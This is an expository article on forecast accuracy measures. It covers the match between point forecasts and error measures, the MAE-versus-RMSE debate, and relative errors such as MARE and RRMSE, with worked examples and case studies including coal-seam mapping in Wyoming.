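The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected epidemic forecasts from many teams, announced the measure it would use. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), the Hub scores point forecasts by absolute error, so teams should report their medians. The US Census Bureau had no such clear target, because it planned to compare its population estimates with the 2010 census using five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. Gneiting called it impossible to design estimates that minimize both.

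Kolassa made this case to business forecasters in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 competition. M4 asked entrants to forecast 100,000 time series and ranked them by a combination of two error measures. One was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the MAE divided by the average error of a simple benchmark on the past data. The other was a percentage error that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the observed value. The median minimizes the expected MASE, but a different forecast generally minimizes the expected percentage error. Even an entrant who knew every distribution perfectly would have had to compromise, because the competition accepted only one point forecast for each value.

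Kolassa's version of the rule is to start with a predictive distribution, even a rough or implicit one, and take a different number from it for each measure. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, cites Kolassa for the stronger claim that scoring one point forecast by several measures usually makes no sense. Under Gneiting's condition, it does make sense when the measures share a best forecast. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) applies the rule to daily sales. For each model, it uses the median to calculate the mean absolute error and the (−1)-median to calculate MAPE.

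The rule matches a forecast to a measure, but which pair to choose depends on what the forecast is for. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for Swiss actuaries, recommends choosing the feature of the distribution based on the business goal, then checking that a strictly consistent measure exists for it before comparing models. For injury claims, the guide uses the mean, because insurers set prices from expected costs and the expected costs of separate claims add up to the expected cost of the whole portfolio.

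Medians do not add up in this way. Kolassa discussed this again in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), using two products whose sales are independent and follow the gamma distribution above. Each product has mean sales of 2, and the mean of the total is 4. Each median is 1.678, so the medians sum to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672. The mismatch is much larger for MAPE, where the best forecasts for the separate products sum to 1.386 but the best forecast for the total is 2.674. A company that needs its product forecasts to sum to its company forecast should therefore ask for means and score them by squared error, unless the distributions are symmetric.

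### When the choice changes a ranking

Many forecasters doubt that this matters much in practice. An older paper, *Forecasting and loss functions*, discusses the related advice to fit a model with the same measure later used to evaluate it. The paper argues that the advice is impractical because a single forecast has many uses, and that there is little evidence that following it would change how methods compare.

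Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues ran a large empirical test of whether the ranking of forecasting methods changes significantly with the error measure (*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, *Journal of the Operational Research Society*, 2022). They found only small discrepancies. Measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors, agreed most closely.

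More recent evidence supports this. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, ranked seven methods on Walmart sales by a scaled version of RMSE and by MASE. Both measures gave the same ranking for total sales, store totals and individual items. On a marketplace's data for 1,887 business customers, the same four of 25 methods ranked highest on both measures, although the one that ranked first on scaled RMSE ranked fourth on MASE. The level of detail mattered far more than the choice of measure. The company's own method ranked second of 19 on the market total and 23rd of 25 on individual customers.

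This is consistent with Gneiting's mathematics, because Koutsandreas and colleagues compared different forecasting methods, and a method that follows the data badly tends to do badly on every measure. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking only if reporting the wrong feature adds more error than the real difference in skill between the methods. With mild skew, it adds very little. For a lognormal distribution, reporting the mean instead of the median raises expected MAE by 0.1% when the logarithm's standard deviation is 0.1, by 3% when it is 0.5 and by 12% when it is 1. If one method's errors are 5% smaller than another's, only the last of these distributions is skewed enough for reporting the wrong feature to reverse the ranking.

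Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared two point forecasts from TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google trained on many time series. The model's own point forecast is its median. They replaced it with the average of the model's nine published quantiles, which is close to its mean, and tested both on series simulated from nine processes. For seven of the processes, the change in MASE was no more than 0.01. For a process with a sudden jump in level, MASE rose from 0.835 to 0.875.

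The remaining process was intermittent demand, such as sales of a spare part that customers rarely order. About 70% of the values were zero, so the median was at or near zero while the mean was well above it. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 200 series at each of four lengths, and the table gives the range across those lengths. RMSSE is the scaled version of RMSE.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
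| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| Mean of past values | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |

Always forecasting zero gave the lowest MASE at every length, lower even than that of a network with 330 million parameters. But the mean of past values had a much lower RMSSE than the zero forecast, and TimesFM-3's two forecasts also ranked in opposite orders under MASE and RMSSE. A shop that chose its forecasts by MASE would order almost nothing and keep running out of stock.

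A mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can also decide a competition. The organizers of a contest to predict changes in monthly deaths from armed conflict had announced squared error, then added a measure with an extra penalty for predicting the wrong direction. On the added measure, a forecast of "no change" beat every submitted model. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that the best forecast under this measure is often much closer to zero than the mean or the median. They built a simple predictive distribution from nine recent months and took two sets of forecasts from it. The means had a mean squared error of 0.575, close to the 0.559 of the organizers' combined model, but scored 0.382 on the added measure, worse than the 0.374 for "no change". Forecasts designed for the added measure scored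 0.363 on it, better than "no change", but their mean squared error was higher, at 0.662.

The choice of measure matters most when the competing predictors are taken from the same distributions, as the median and the mode are in the 2025 experiment of Hristopulos and colleagues. Because both predictors use the same model, any difference between their errors comes from chance, how well each predictor suits the measure, and errors in the shared distribution.

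## Bias and size of error: ME, MAE and RMSE

ME, MAE and RMSE are all calculated from the same errors, but two forecasts can tie on one measure and differ widely on another. For example, suppose a shop sells 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11 units on five days. Forecast A is one unit too high every day. Forecast B is exactly right on the first four days and five units too low on the last. Forecast C is 6 every day, which is the average of the five observations.

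| Forecast | Values | Errors | ME | MAE | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 4, 5, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | +1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | −4, −2, −1, 2, 5 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.16 |

Forecast C has an ME of zero because its errors cancel out, although it is wrong every day and has the largest MAE and RMSE. A shop that orders once for all five days could still use it, because its total of 30 units equals the total sales, but a shop that orders fresh stock every morning could not.

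A and B have the same MAE, but B's RMSE is more than twice A's, because squaring gives B's single five-unit miss 25 times the weight of a one-unit miss.

### Splitting RMSE into bias and spread

Write $\bar e$ for the ME. Each error is the sum of $\bar e$ and its own departure from $\bar e$. Squaring this sum and averaging over all $n$ errors gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2 = \bar e^2 + 2\bar e\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum (e_i-\bar e) + \frac{1}{n}\sum (e_i-\bar e)^2.$$

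The middle term is zero, because departures from an average always sum to zero. The last term is the variance of the errors, so

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \mathrm{ME}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

For A this is 1 = 1 + 0, for B it is 5 = 1 + 4, and for C it is 10 = 0 + 10.

The split shows how much a constant correction could help. A's error is all bias, so subtracting 1 from every forecast would make A perfect, but no constant correction can lower C's RMSE. In Hyndman's example of fitting and test errors, the test data had an ME of 21.6 and an RMSE of 35.1, so bias made up 38% of the mean squared error. Adding 21.6 to every forecast would have lowered the RMSE to 27.7. But nobody knows the ME of the test data in advance, and a correction estimated from the fitting data would have been only 9.9, which would have lowered the RMSE to 30.0.

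Removing bias can increase the MAE. Adding 1 to all of B's forecasts changes the errors from 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 to −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4. The RMSE falls from 2.24 to 2, but the MAE rises from 1 to 1.6. The best constant shift is the mean error for RMSE and the median error for MAE, which is zero for B.

### Reading the three measures together

For any set of $n$ errors,

$$|\mathrm{ME}| \le \mathrm{MAE} \le \mathrm{RMSE} \le \sqrt{n}\times\mathrm{MAE}.$$

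The left-hand inequality holds because errors of opposite sign cancel in the ME but not in the MAE. If MAE equals the size of the ME, no two errors have opposite signs. This is true of both A, which is never too low, and B, which is never too high.

The middle inequality follows from applying the split above to the absolute errors, whose average is the MAE:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \mathrm{MAE}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(|e|).$$

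A variance cannot be negative, so RMSE is never below MAE. They are equal only when every miss has the same size, as in A. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract on ocean forecasting, uses this identity to explain why a few outliers affect RMSE more than MAE.

The right-hand inequality follows from squaring the sum of the absolute errors. The square contains every squared error plus products that cannot be negative, so $\sum e_i^2 \le (\sum |e_i|)^2$. Dividing both sides by $n$ and taking the square root gives the upper limit on RMSE. A forecast reaches this limit when all its error falls on one value, as in B, whose RMSE is √5 × 1, or 2.24.

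An RMSE far above the MAE means that a few errors are much larger than the rest. For comparison, errors that follow a bell curve centered on zero give an RMSE about 1.25 times the MAE. The largest absolute error must be at least RMSE² divided by MAE. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, mention a comparison of modeled nitrogen dioxide with satellite readings in which RMSE was between 1.63 and 2.29 times MAE. At 2.29, at least one error must have been more than five times the MAE.

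A large bias can hide this signal. If B's forecasts were all 100 units higher, its MAE and RMSE would both be about 99, although one error would still differ from the others by 5. Subtracting the ME from every error first makes the ratio more informative.

Readers can also use the inequalities to find mistakes in published tables. *When Error Metrics Contradict* (2026) identifies a paper in *Artificial Intelligence Review* that printed RMSE values smaller than the matching MAE values, which is impossible. Forgetting the square root is one way to make this mistake. If every error is 0.5, the MAE and RMSE are both 0.5, but the mean squared error is 0.25. The check still works on averages over many series, since RMSE is at least as large as MAE for each series.

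### Enlarging one error

Forecast A's last value is 12, one unit too high. In the next table, this value increases step by step while the other four errors stay at −1.

| Last forecast | Size of last error | MAE | RMSE | Last error's share of total absolute error | Its share of total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |
| 13 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.26 | 33% | 50% |
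| 16 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.41 | 56% | 86% |
| 21 | 10 | 2.8 | 4.56 | 71% | 96% |
| 31 | 20 | 4.8 | 8.99 | 83% | 99% |
| 111 | 100 | 20.8 | 44.73 | 96% | 99.96% |

When the last error is 10, the other four days have almost no influence on RMSE. Outliers also affect MAE, which rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of error, without limit. RMSE rises slowly at first and then by almost 0.45 (1/√5) per unit. Both rates are smaller in a larger data set, but the rate for MAE shrinks faster. With 500 errors, one very large error adds 0.002 to MAE and about 0.045 to RMSE for each unit it grows.

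*Statistical parameters for assessing environmental model performance related to sample size* (Zhu, 2022) reports that one method for estimating how strongly seawater absorbs light had a median absolute error of only 0.016 on 500 simulated samples. Its MAE was 0.090 and its RMSE was 0.261 because a few errors were very large, up to 2.741. That largest error alone accounts for 6% of the total absolute error and 22% of the total squared error.

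### Whether to prefer MAE or RMSE

Willmott and Matsuura (2005) called RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error (RMSE)*, and earth scientists have argued over these measures since. Willmott and Matsuura object that RMSE depends on the average size of the errors, how much those sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. MAE depends only on the average size.

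They are right that RMSE mixes average size with variability. In their example, sets of four errors all had an MAE of 2, but their RMSE ranged from 2 to 4. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017), in the *Eos* article *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, add that RMSE can rise while MAE falls. For example, replacing forecast A with one whose only error is 4 would lower MAE from 1 to 0.8 and raise RMSE from 1 to 1.79. They conclude that RMSE overestimates the average error and makes models look less accurate than they are, but this is true only for readers who mistake RMSE for the average error. Chai and Draxler reply that sets of errors with the same RMSE can also have different MAEs. If one of five errors is 2.24 and the rest are zero, the RMSE is 1, the same as A's, but the MAE is only 0.45.

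Which of two such forecasts is better depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. If one five-unit error does as much harm as five one-unit errors, MAE measures the harm correctly. If it does more, RMSE may be the closer measure. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) likewise recommends RMSE where large errors are especially undesirable.

The objection about the number of errors is weaker. The upper limit of √n × MAE grows with $n$, but RMSE itself need not. Duplicating all five days of forecast B raises the limit but leaves RMSE at 2.24. Zhu tested this by drawing 400 random subsets of every size from two sets of ocean data. The average MAE stayed flat as the subsets grew, while the average RMSE rose at first and levelled off after about 20 to 50 samples. The early rise occurs because RMSE is the square root of an average that varies a lot in small samples. For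 normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average RMSE is 0.80 with one error, 0.95 with five and 0.995 with fifty. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura also point out that larger regions and longer periods tend to contain more outliers, but in that case the errors themselves have changed as well as their number.

Willmott and colleagues also claimed that measures based on squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. In their example, distances of 2, 3 and 4 obey the rule, since 4 is less than 2 + 3, but their squares do not, since 16 is more than 4 + 9. Chai and Draxler showed that this objection applies to the mean squared error but not to its square root, the RMSE. For example, if one forecast has an RMSE of 3 and a second differs from it by a root mean square of 2, the second forecast's RMSE cannot exceed 5.

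### Normal errors and heavier tails

Chai and Draxler argue for RMSE mainly because it describes normally distributed errors well. They simulated such errors with a standard deviation of 1. In samples of 100 or more, every RMSE was within 5% of the true value, but in samples of four, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48.

For unbiased normal errors, multiplying MAE by 1.25 also estimates the standard deviation, with only slightly less precision than RMSE. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, traces this comparison to a dispute between the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who favored absolute errors, and the statistician Ronald Fisher. In 1920 Fisher stressed that, for strictly normal data, the absolute measure is only 88% as efficient, which means MAE needs 100 errors to match the precision RMSE gets from 88.

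This advantage depends on the errors being almost perfectly normal. *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) calculates the efficiency for several symmetric distributions. The table adds the ratio of RMSE to MAE for each distribution in large samples.

| Distribution of the errors | RMSE ÷ MAE | Efficiency of MAE relative to RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform (all sizes up to a limit equally likely) | 1.15 | 0.60 |
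| Normal | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Normal, with 0.175% of errors from a curve three times as wide | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom (heavier tails) | 1.36 | 2.35 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavier tails) | 1.41 | 1.25 |

If about one error in 570 comes from the wider curve, RMSE loses its advantage, and no analyst could detect so small a departure from normal in an ordinary data set. Real data are usually much further from normal. Hampel reports that 5–10% of the values in a typical data set are wrong, and cites an analysis of nine long series of careful measurements whose errors resembled a Student's t distribution with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom.

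The table also contradicts Chai and Draxler's remark that MAE suits uniformly distributed errors, since MAE does worst on them. The 2017 ocean-forecasting abstract mistakenly calls MAE more robust than RMSE because MAE varies less from sample to sample, but MAE is also smaller. With $n$ normal errors of standard deviation 1, the variance of MAE is about $0.36/n$, against $0.50/n$ for RMSE. Multiplying MAE by 1.25, so that both estimate the standard deviation, raises its variance to $0.57/n$.

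Chai and Draxler argue that the normal distribution already allows for outliers, then add that it may be justifiable to discard errors several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The normal distribution allows for occasional large errors, but not for errors of that size. Discarding them is reasonable if someone recorded the observation wrongly. If the observation is right, the forecast failed, and removing the error makes the forecast look better than it was.

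Chai and Draxler also favor squared errors because absolute values make gradients harder to calculate. That matters for fitting a model but not for scoring existing forecasts. A more relevant advantage is that mean squared error can be split into bias and variance, but Robeson and Willmott (2023), in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, derived a split for MAE as well.

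### Letting the errors choose

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, rejects the idea that either measure is better in general. Suppose the errors are independent and all come from the same distribution. If it is normal, the logarithm of the probability density of the data is

$$-n\ln\sigma - \frac{n}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum e_i^2.$$

The model that makes the data most probable is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squares, which also has the lowest RMSE. If the distribution is Laplace with scale $b$, the logarithm is

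$$-n\ln(2b) - \frac{1}{b}\sum |e_i|,$$

and the most probable model is the one with the lowest MAE.

Hodson proposes using the errors themselves to judge which distribution fits better. For a single set of $n$ errors, the best-fitting normal curve centered on zero has $\sigma$ equal to the RMSE, and the best-fitting Laplace curve centered on zero has $b$ equal to the MAE. Their log-likelihoods are $-n(\ln \mathrm{RMSE} + 1.419)$ for the normal and $-n(\ln \mathrm{MAE} + 1.693)$ for the Laplace. The normal therefore fits better if RMSE is less than 1.32 times MAE, and the Laplace fits better if it is more.

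By this test, the Laplace distribution fits better in Chai and Draxler's own satellite example, where the ratios are 1.63 to 2.29, and in all six of Zhu's combinations of method and data, where they are 1.8 to 2.9. These ratios are also well above the Laplace's 1.41, so perhaps neither distribution fits well. For such cases, Hodson suggests options such as transforming the data or building a more suitable error distribution.

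Hodson's argument is about which model most probably produced the data, so it does not establish which forecast is most useful. For example, an insurer who needs expected costs should still score forecasts by squared error, even if the errors look more like a Laplace distribution.

Hodson also warns against reporting both RMSE and MAE when the evidence clearly favors one. In the paper's open peer review (2022), an anonymous referee objected that such evidence is rarely easy to get and that using several measures protects against the mistakes of relying on one. Hodson answered, correctly, that the likelihoods are easy to calculate, but they can be inconclusive on a short test segment. With 51 independent errors and an RMSE/MAE ratio of 1.25, they favor the normal distribution over the Laplace by a factor of only about 12, and correlated errors would provide less evidence.

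Reporting both MAE and RMSE seems better, since a reader needs both to calculate their ratio. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) recommends using the ratio alongside them. Reporting both is also common in current work. For example, *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses RMSE to evaluate forecasts of the mean and adds MAE because large errors affect it less.

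### Units and the largest series

ME, MAE and RMSE have the same units as the data. Averaging errors or dropping their signs does not change the units, and the square root in RMSE converts squared units back to the original ones. Switching from inches to millimeters therefore multiplies all three measures by 25.4. Having the same units as the data makes the measures easy to interpret for one series, but it causes problems when an analyst averages them over several.

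Suppose a shop sells pianos and pencils. One method's weekly forecasts miss piano sales by 1 on average and pencil sales by 1,100. Another method's forecasts miss by 3 and 1,000. The average MAE is 550.5 for the first method and 501.5 for the second, so the second appears better although its piano errors are three times as large. If the shop counts pencils in boxes of 1,000, the same forecasts have average MAEs of 1.05 and 2.0, and the first method appears better.

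Squaring increases the weight of large series. If errors grow in proportion to sales, a series ten times as large as another contributes ten times as much to the average MAE but 100 times as much to a mean squared error calculated over both. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) concludes that RMSE is useful only when the expected squared error is the same for every prediction, which is rarely true when the values span several orders of magnitude. That goes too far if a unit of error matters equally in every series, because it may then be right for the largest series to determine the result. But the warning is fair for anyone who wants to know which method forecasts a typical series best.

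In the M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series, Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that just five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings.

Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, tested how much such rankings depend on the series used. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the same competition and divided each group into five subsamples of about 20. In every subsample, they ranked 11 or 13 forecasting methods by each of six error measures. They calculated the rank correlation between subsamples, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

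| Measure | Average rank correlation between subsamples |
| --- | --- |
| RMSE | 0.20 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of errors relative to a random walk | 0.53 |
| Median of errors relative to a random walk | 0.58 |
| Share of forecasts better than a random walk | 0.70 |

For quarterly series forecast eight quarters ahead, the correlation between the methods' RMSE rankings in different subsamples was −0.13, so a method's rank in one subsample did not usefully indicate its rank in another. Armstrong and Collopy estimated that, for annual forecasts one year ahead, a comparison using RMSE would need 170 series to reach the same statistical significance as a comparison using the share of better forecasts with 18 series.

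RMSE was the only one of the six measures that squared the errors and the only one with units, so the experiment does not show whether squaring or scale caused the problem. Armstrong and Collopy did not test MAE, which has units but does not square the errors, so their results do not show that MAE would have been more reliable. Their results also do not show that RMSE is unreliable for comparing forecasts of a single series. They considered RMSE more useful for decisions than the other five measures, because the money a business loses on unsold stock depends on the number of units rather than the percentage error.

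Series from a single simulated process, like the 500 in the 2025 experiment, share the same units and typical size, which removes most of the scale problem. When series differ in size, analysts usually remove the scale before averaging, either with relative measures such as MARE or with MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006) introduced in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*.

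## Relative errors: MARE and RRMSE

MARE and RRMSE remove the units by dividing each error by its own observed value. A miss of 3 pianos in 30 then counts the same as a miss of 1,000 pencils in 10,000. The division also changes how much each error counts within a single series and can reverse the ranking that RMSE gives.

The shop in the earlier example sold 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11 units. Forecast A was one unit too high every day, forecast B was exact until the last day, when it was five units too low, and forecast C was 6 every day.

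| Forecast | Size of each error ÷ observed value | MAE | RMSE | MARE | RRMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.20, 0.13, 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.233 | 0.274 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.45 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.091 | 0.203 |
| C | 2.00, 0.50, 0.20, 0.25, 0.45 | 2.8 | 3.16 | 0.681 | 0.955 |

A has a much lower RMSE than B, but B has a lower MARE and RRMSE. A's one-unit miss on the day with two sales is a 50% error, while B's five-unit miss on the day with eleven sales is a 45% error. A's relative error on the first day alone is therefore larger than B's total relative error.

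MARE is an MAE in which each error has weight $1/y$, and RRMSE gives each squared error weight $1/y^2$. The same error therefore counts 5.5 times as much on the first day as on the last in MARE, and about 30 times as much in the sum of squared errors used to compute RRMSE. If B's five-unit error had been on the first day instead, with a forecast of 7, its MAE and RMSE would not have changed, but its MARE would have risen to 0.5 and its RRMSE to 1.12.

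These weights make sense when the harm from an error depends on its size relative to the true value. Proppe and colleagues adjusted a formula for the weak attraction between molecules, using energies that varied by a factor of 320. Minimizing an absolute error would have favored the strongly attracted pairs over the weakly attracted ones, so they minimized MARE. The choice did not affect their main comparison. On three sets of test molecules, MARE and MAE ranked four versions of the formula in the same order, apart from one tie.

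MAREs from different data sets are hard to compare. The best version of the formula had a MARE of 8.2% on one test set and 20.1% on a second, although its MAE was lower on the second (0.07 against 0.19 kilocalories per mole). The MARE was higher there because the second set contained more small energies.

### Observations near zero

*Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* gives an example of six areas whose true values, such as populations, run from 100,000 down to 100. The first set of estimates is wrong by 2% everywhere. The second is wrong by 1% in the five larger areas, but by 10 people instead of 2 in the smallest. MAPE rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, although the total error falls from 3,322 people to 1,670. Compared with the first set, a third has a larger error in the biggest area and slightly smaller errors in the next four. Its MAPE is 1.97%,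 slightly below the first set's, but its total error is higher, at 4,124 people.

The effect grows without limit as an observation approaches zero. Suppose the shop sells flour by the kilogram, so the first day's sales can be any positive amount, and forecast A is still one kilogram too high every day. Its MAE and RMSE are both 1 in every row below.

| First day's sales | A's MARE | A's RRMSE | First day's share of total relative error |
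| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.274 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.475 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.908 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 4.48 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 44.7 | 99% |

In the last row, the other four days hardly affect the result. The ratio of RRMSE to MARE can be used to detect this, because the inequalities for RMSE and MAE also apply to relative errors. RRMSE is never below MARE, and with five observations it is at most 2.24 times MARE. The ratio in the last row is nearly that high. Across the 500 simulated series in the 2025 experiment, RRMSE has a long upper tail.

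If an observation is zero, both measures are undefined. Dropping the zeros would exclude every sales forecast for a day with no sales. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* shows that zeros are common in ordinary data. Two of its three examples, monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, include zeros. Hewamalage and colleagues advise choosing a measure that is robust for the data, which for relative measures means checking the smallest observations first.

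### Scales with an arbitrary zero

Relative errors only make sense if zero means none of the quantity. Switching from inches to millimeters multiplies the error and the observation by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit also moves the zero, which changes the ratio.

Suppose the temperature is 2 °C on one day and 20 °C on another. Forecaster P misses the cold day by 1 °C and gets the warm day right. Forecaster Q gets the cold day right and misses the warm day by 4 °C. In Celsius, P's MARE is 25% and Q's is 10%, so Q looks better. In Fahrenheit, the temperatures are 35.6 and 68 degrees and the misses are 1.8 and 7.2 degrees. P's MARE is now 2.5% and Q's is 5.3%, so P looks better. Changing the scale reverses the ranking by MARE, but MAE and RMSE favor P on either scale.

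Using the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, does not make MARE informative about weather. Ordinary air temperatures range from about 250 to 310 K, so dividing by them is much like dividing by a constant.

### Why low forecasts do well

When the observed value is positive and the forecast isn't negative, a forecast that is too low has an absolute relative error of at most 100%, because the lowest possible forecast is zero. There is no limit on the error of a forecast that is too high. If a shop sells 10 units, a forecast of 0 has an error of 100% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 400%.

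Always forecasting zero gives a MARE and an RRMSE of exactly 1 for any positive data, so any method with a MARE above 1 does worse on that measure than a forecast that ignores the data.

Tofallis (2015) argues in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and that few practitioners know this. If one method always forecasts half the observed value and another always forecasts double, both are wrong by a factor of two, but their MAPEs are 50% and 100%.

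MAPE grows equally fast on both sides of the observed value. If sales are 10, forecasts of 5 and 15 both have an error of 50%. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) therefore disputes that MAPE favors low forecasts. But a forecaster has to choose a number before the outcome is known. Suppose sales will be either 5 or 20, with equal chances.

| Forecast | Expected MAE | Expected MARE |
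| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.375 |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 0.938 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Expected MAE is the same for all three forecasts, but expected MARE is four times as high for 20 as for 5. Tofallis is right about choosing between methods, because a method has to forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

The bias grows as the outcome becomes more uncertain. If the logarithm of a lognormal outcome has a standard deviation of 0.1, the forecast with the lowest expected MARE (the reweighted median described earlier) is only 1% below the ordinary median. At 0.5 it is 22% below, and the outcome exceeds it 69% of the time. At 1 it is 63% below. MARE is therefore fairly safe for electricity demand that a model can predict within a few percent, but much less safe for sales of a new product.

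The epidemic paper prefers MAPE to symmetric MAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the observed value. It says that symmetric MAPE favors high forecasts. This is correct for a known outcome. If sales are 10, a forecast of 5 has an error of 67%, while a forecast of 15 has an error of 40%. Symmetric MAPE also can't distinguish between positive forecasts when sales are zero, because each gives an error of 200%.

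### Three meanings of RRMSE

The term "relative RMSE" refers to at least three calculations. The next table shows their results for forecasts A and B, with C as the rival method.

| Calculation | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide each error by its own observed value, then take the root mean square | 0.274 | 0.203 |
| Divide RMSE by the mean of the observed values | 0.167 | 0.373 |
| Divide RMSE by a rival method's RMSE | 0.316 | 0.707 |

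B is better on the first calculation and A is better on the other two. Those two divide every method's RMSE by the same number, either the observed mean or a rival's RMSE, so on a single data set they always rank methods as RMSE does. Only the first calculation gives extra weight to small observations.

Other names are no more reliable. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) calls the first calculation root mean square percentage error and the third relative root mean squared error. In the *Loss Functions* paper, the printed formula for root mean squared percentage error adds the signed errors before squaring, so errors in opposite directions cancel. That formula gives forecast C an error of zero, although the paper's description of the measure matches the first calculation.

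RRMSE can also be calculated for a single quantity over repeated simulations. In *An Unbiased Predictor for Skewed Response Variable with Measurement Error in Covariate*, Mosaferi, Ghosh and Sugasawa estimate figures for small geographic areas and calculate a separate RRMSE for each. They average an area's squared errors over the simulations, take the square root and divide by the area's true value. This measures how reliable the estimate for that area is, whereas the other versions combine many observations.

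The surest way to tell which version a paper used is to find the formula and see whether the observed value is inside the sum. If the paper prints no formula, a reader can try the following checks:

- Divide the printed RMSE by the mean of the data. A match points to the second calculation.
- Look for a method whose RRMSE is exactly 1. It is probably the rival in the third calculation.
- Compare RRMSE with MARE. If RRMSE is lower, it can't be the first calculation.
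- Look for zeros in the data, which also rule out the first calculation.

### Coal seams in Wyoming

In one study, the choice of version determines which of two models has the lower error. *Stochastic Local Interaction Model* (Hristopulos, Pavlides and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary kriging, the established method, with a stochastic local interaction (SLI) model, using coal thickness measurements from 11,416 drill holes in Wyoming's Gillette field. Like kriging, the SLI model averages nearby measurements, but it adjusts the size of the neighborhood to how densely the holes are spaced and avoids kriging's most demanding calculation. It filled in the map in about 12 minutes, compared with 43 for kriging.

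The table gives the leave-one-out results, with the better one in each row in bold.

| Measure | Ordinary kriging | SLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ME (m) | **0.00040** | 0.00056 |
| MAE (m) | 1.179 | **1.120** |
| RMSE (m) | 1.807 | **1.703** |
| Largest absolute error (m) | 16.73 | **14.88** |
| R | 0.803 | **0.822** |
| MARE | 0.2480 | 0.2480 |
| RRMSE | **0.8312** | 0.8527 |

The paper reports that kriging had less bias and was better on both relative measures. But its table shows the same MARE for both methods, so any difference in MARE is below the fourth decimal place.

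Kriging's advantage on bias is negligible. The two MEs differ by less than 0.2 millimeters, in seams that average 7.83 meters. Even if the errors at all the holes were independent, chance would typically move an ME by about 17 millimeters. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 100 random splits, kriging's median ME was closer to zero with 10% of the holes as training data, but SLI's was closer with 90%.

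SLI had a lower RMSE than kriging but a higher RRMSE, so its errors must have been larger than kriging's mainly on thin seams, where the same miss is a larger relative error. SLI's average error of 1.12 meters is 14% of the mean seam thickness but 339% of the thinnest seam, which measured 0.33 meters.

SLI may have a higher RRMSE than kriging because of very few holes. The gap corresponds to a difference of about 413 in the sum of squared relative errors. A single hole with a 0.33-meter seam could produce all of it, if kriging predicted that hole exactly and SLI missed by 6.7 meters. Both methods made some errors of that size. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether one hole or hundreds caused the gap, but a list of the largest relative errors would show this.

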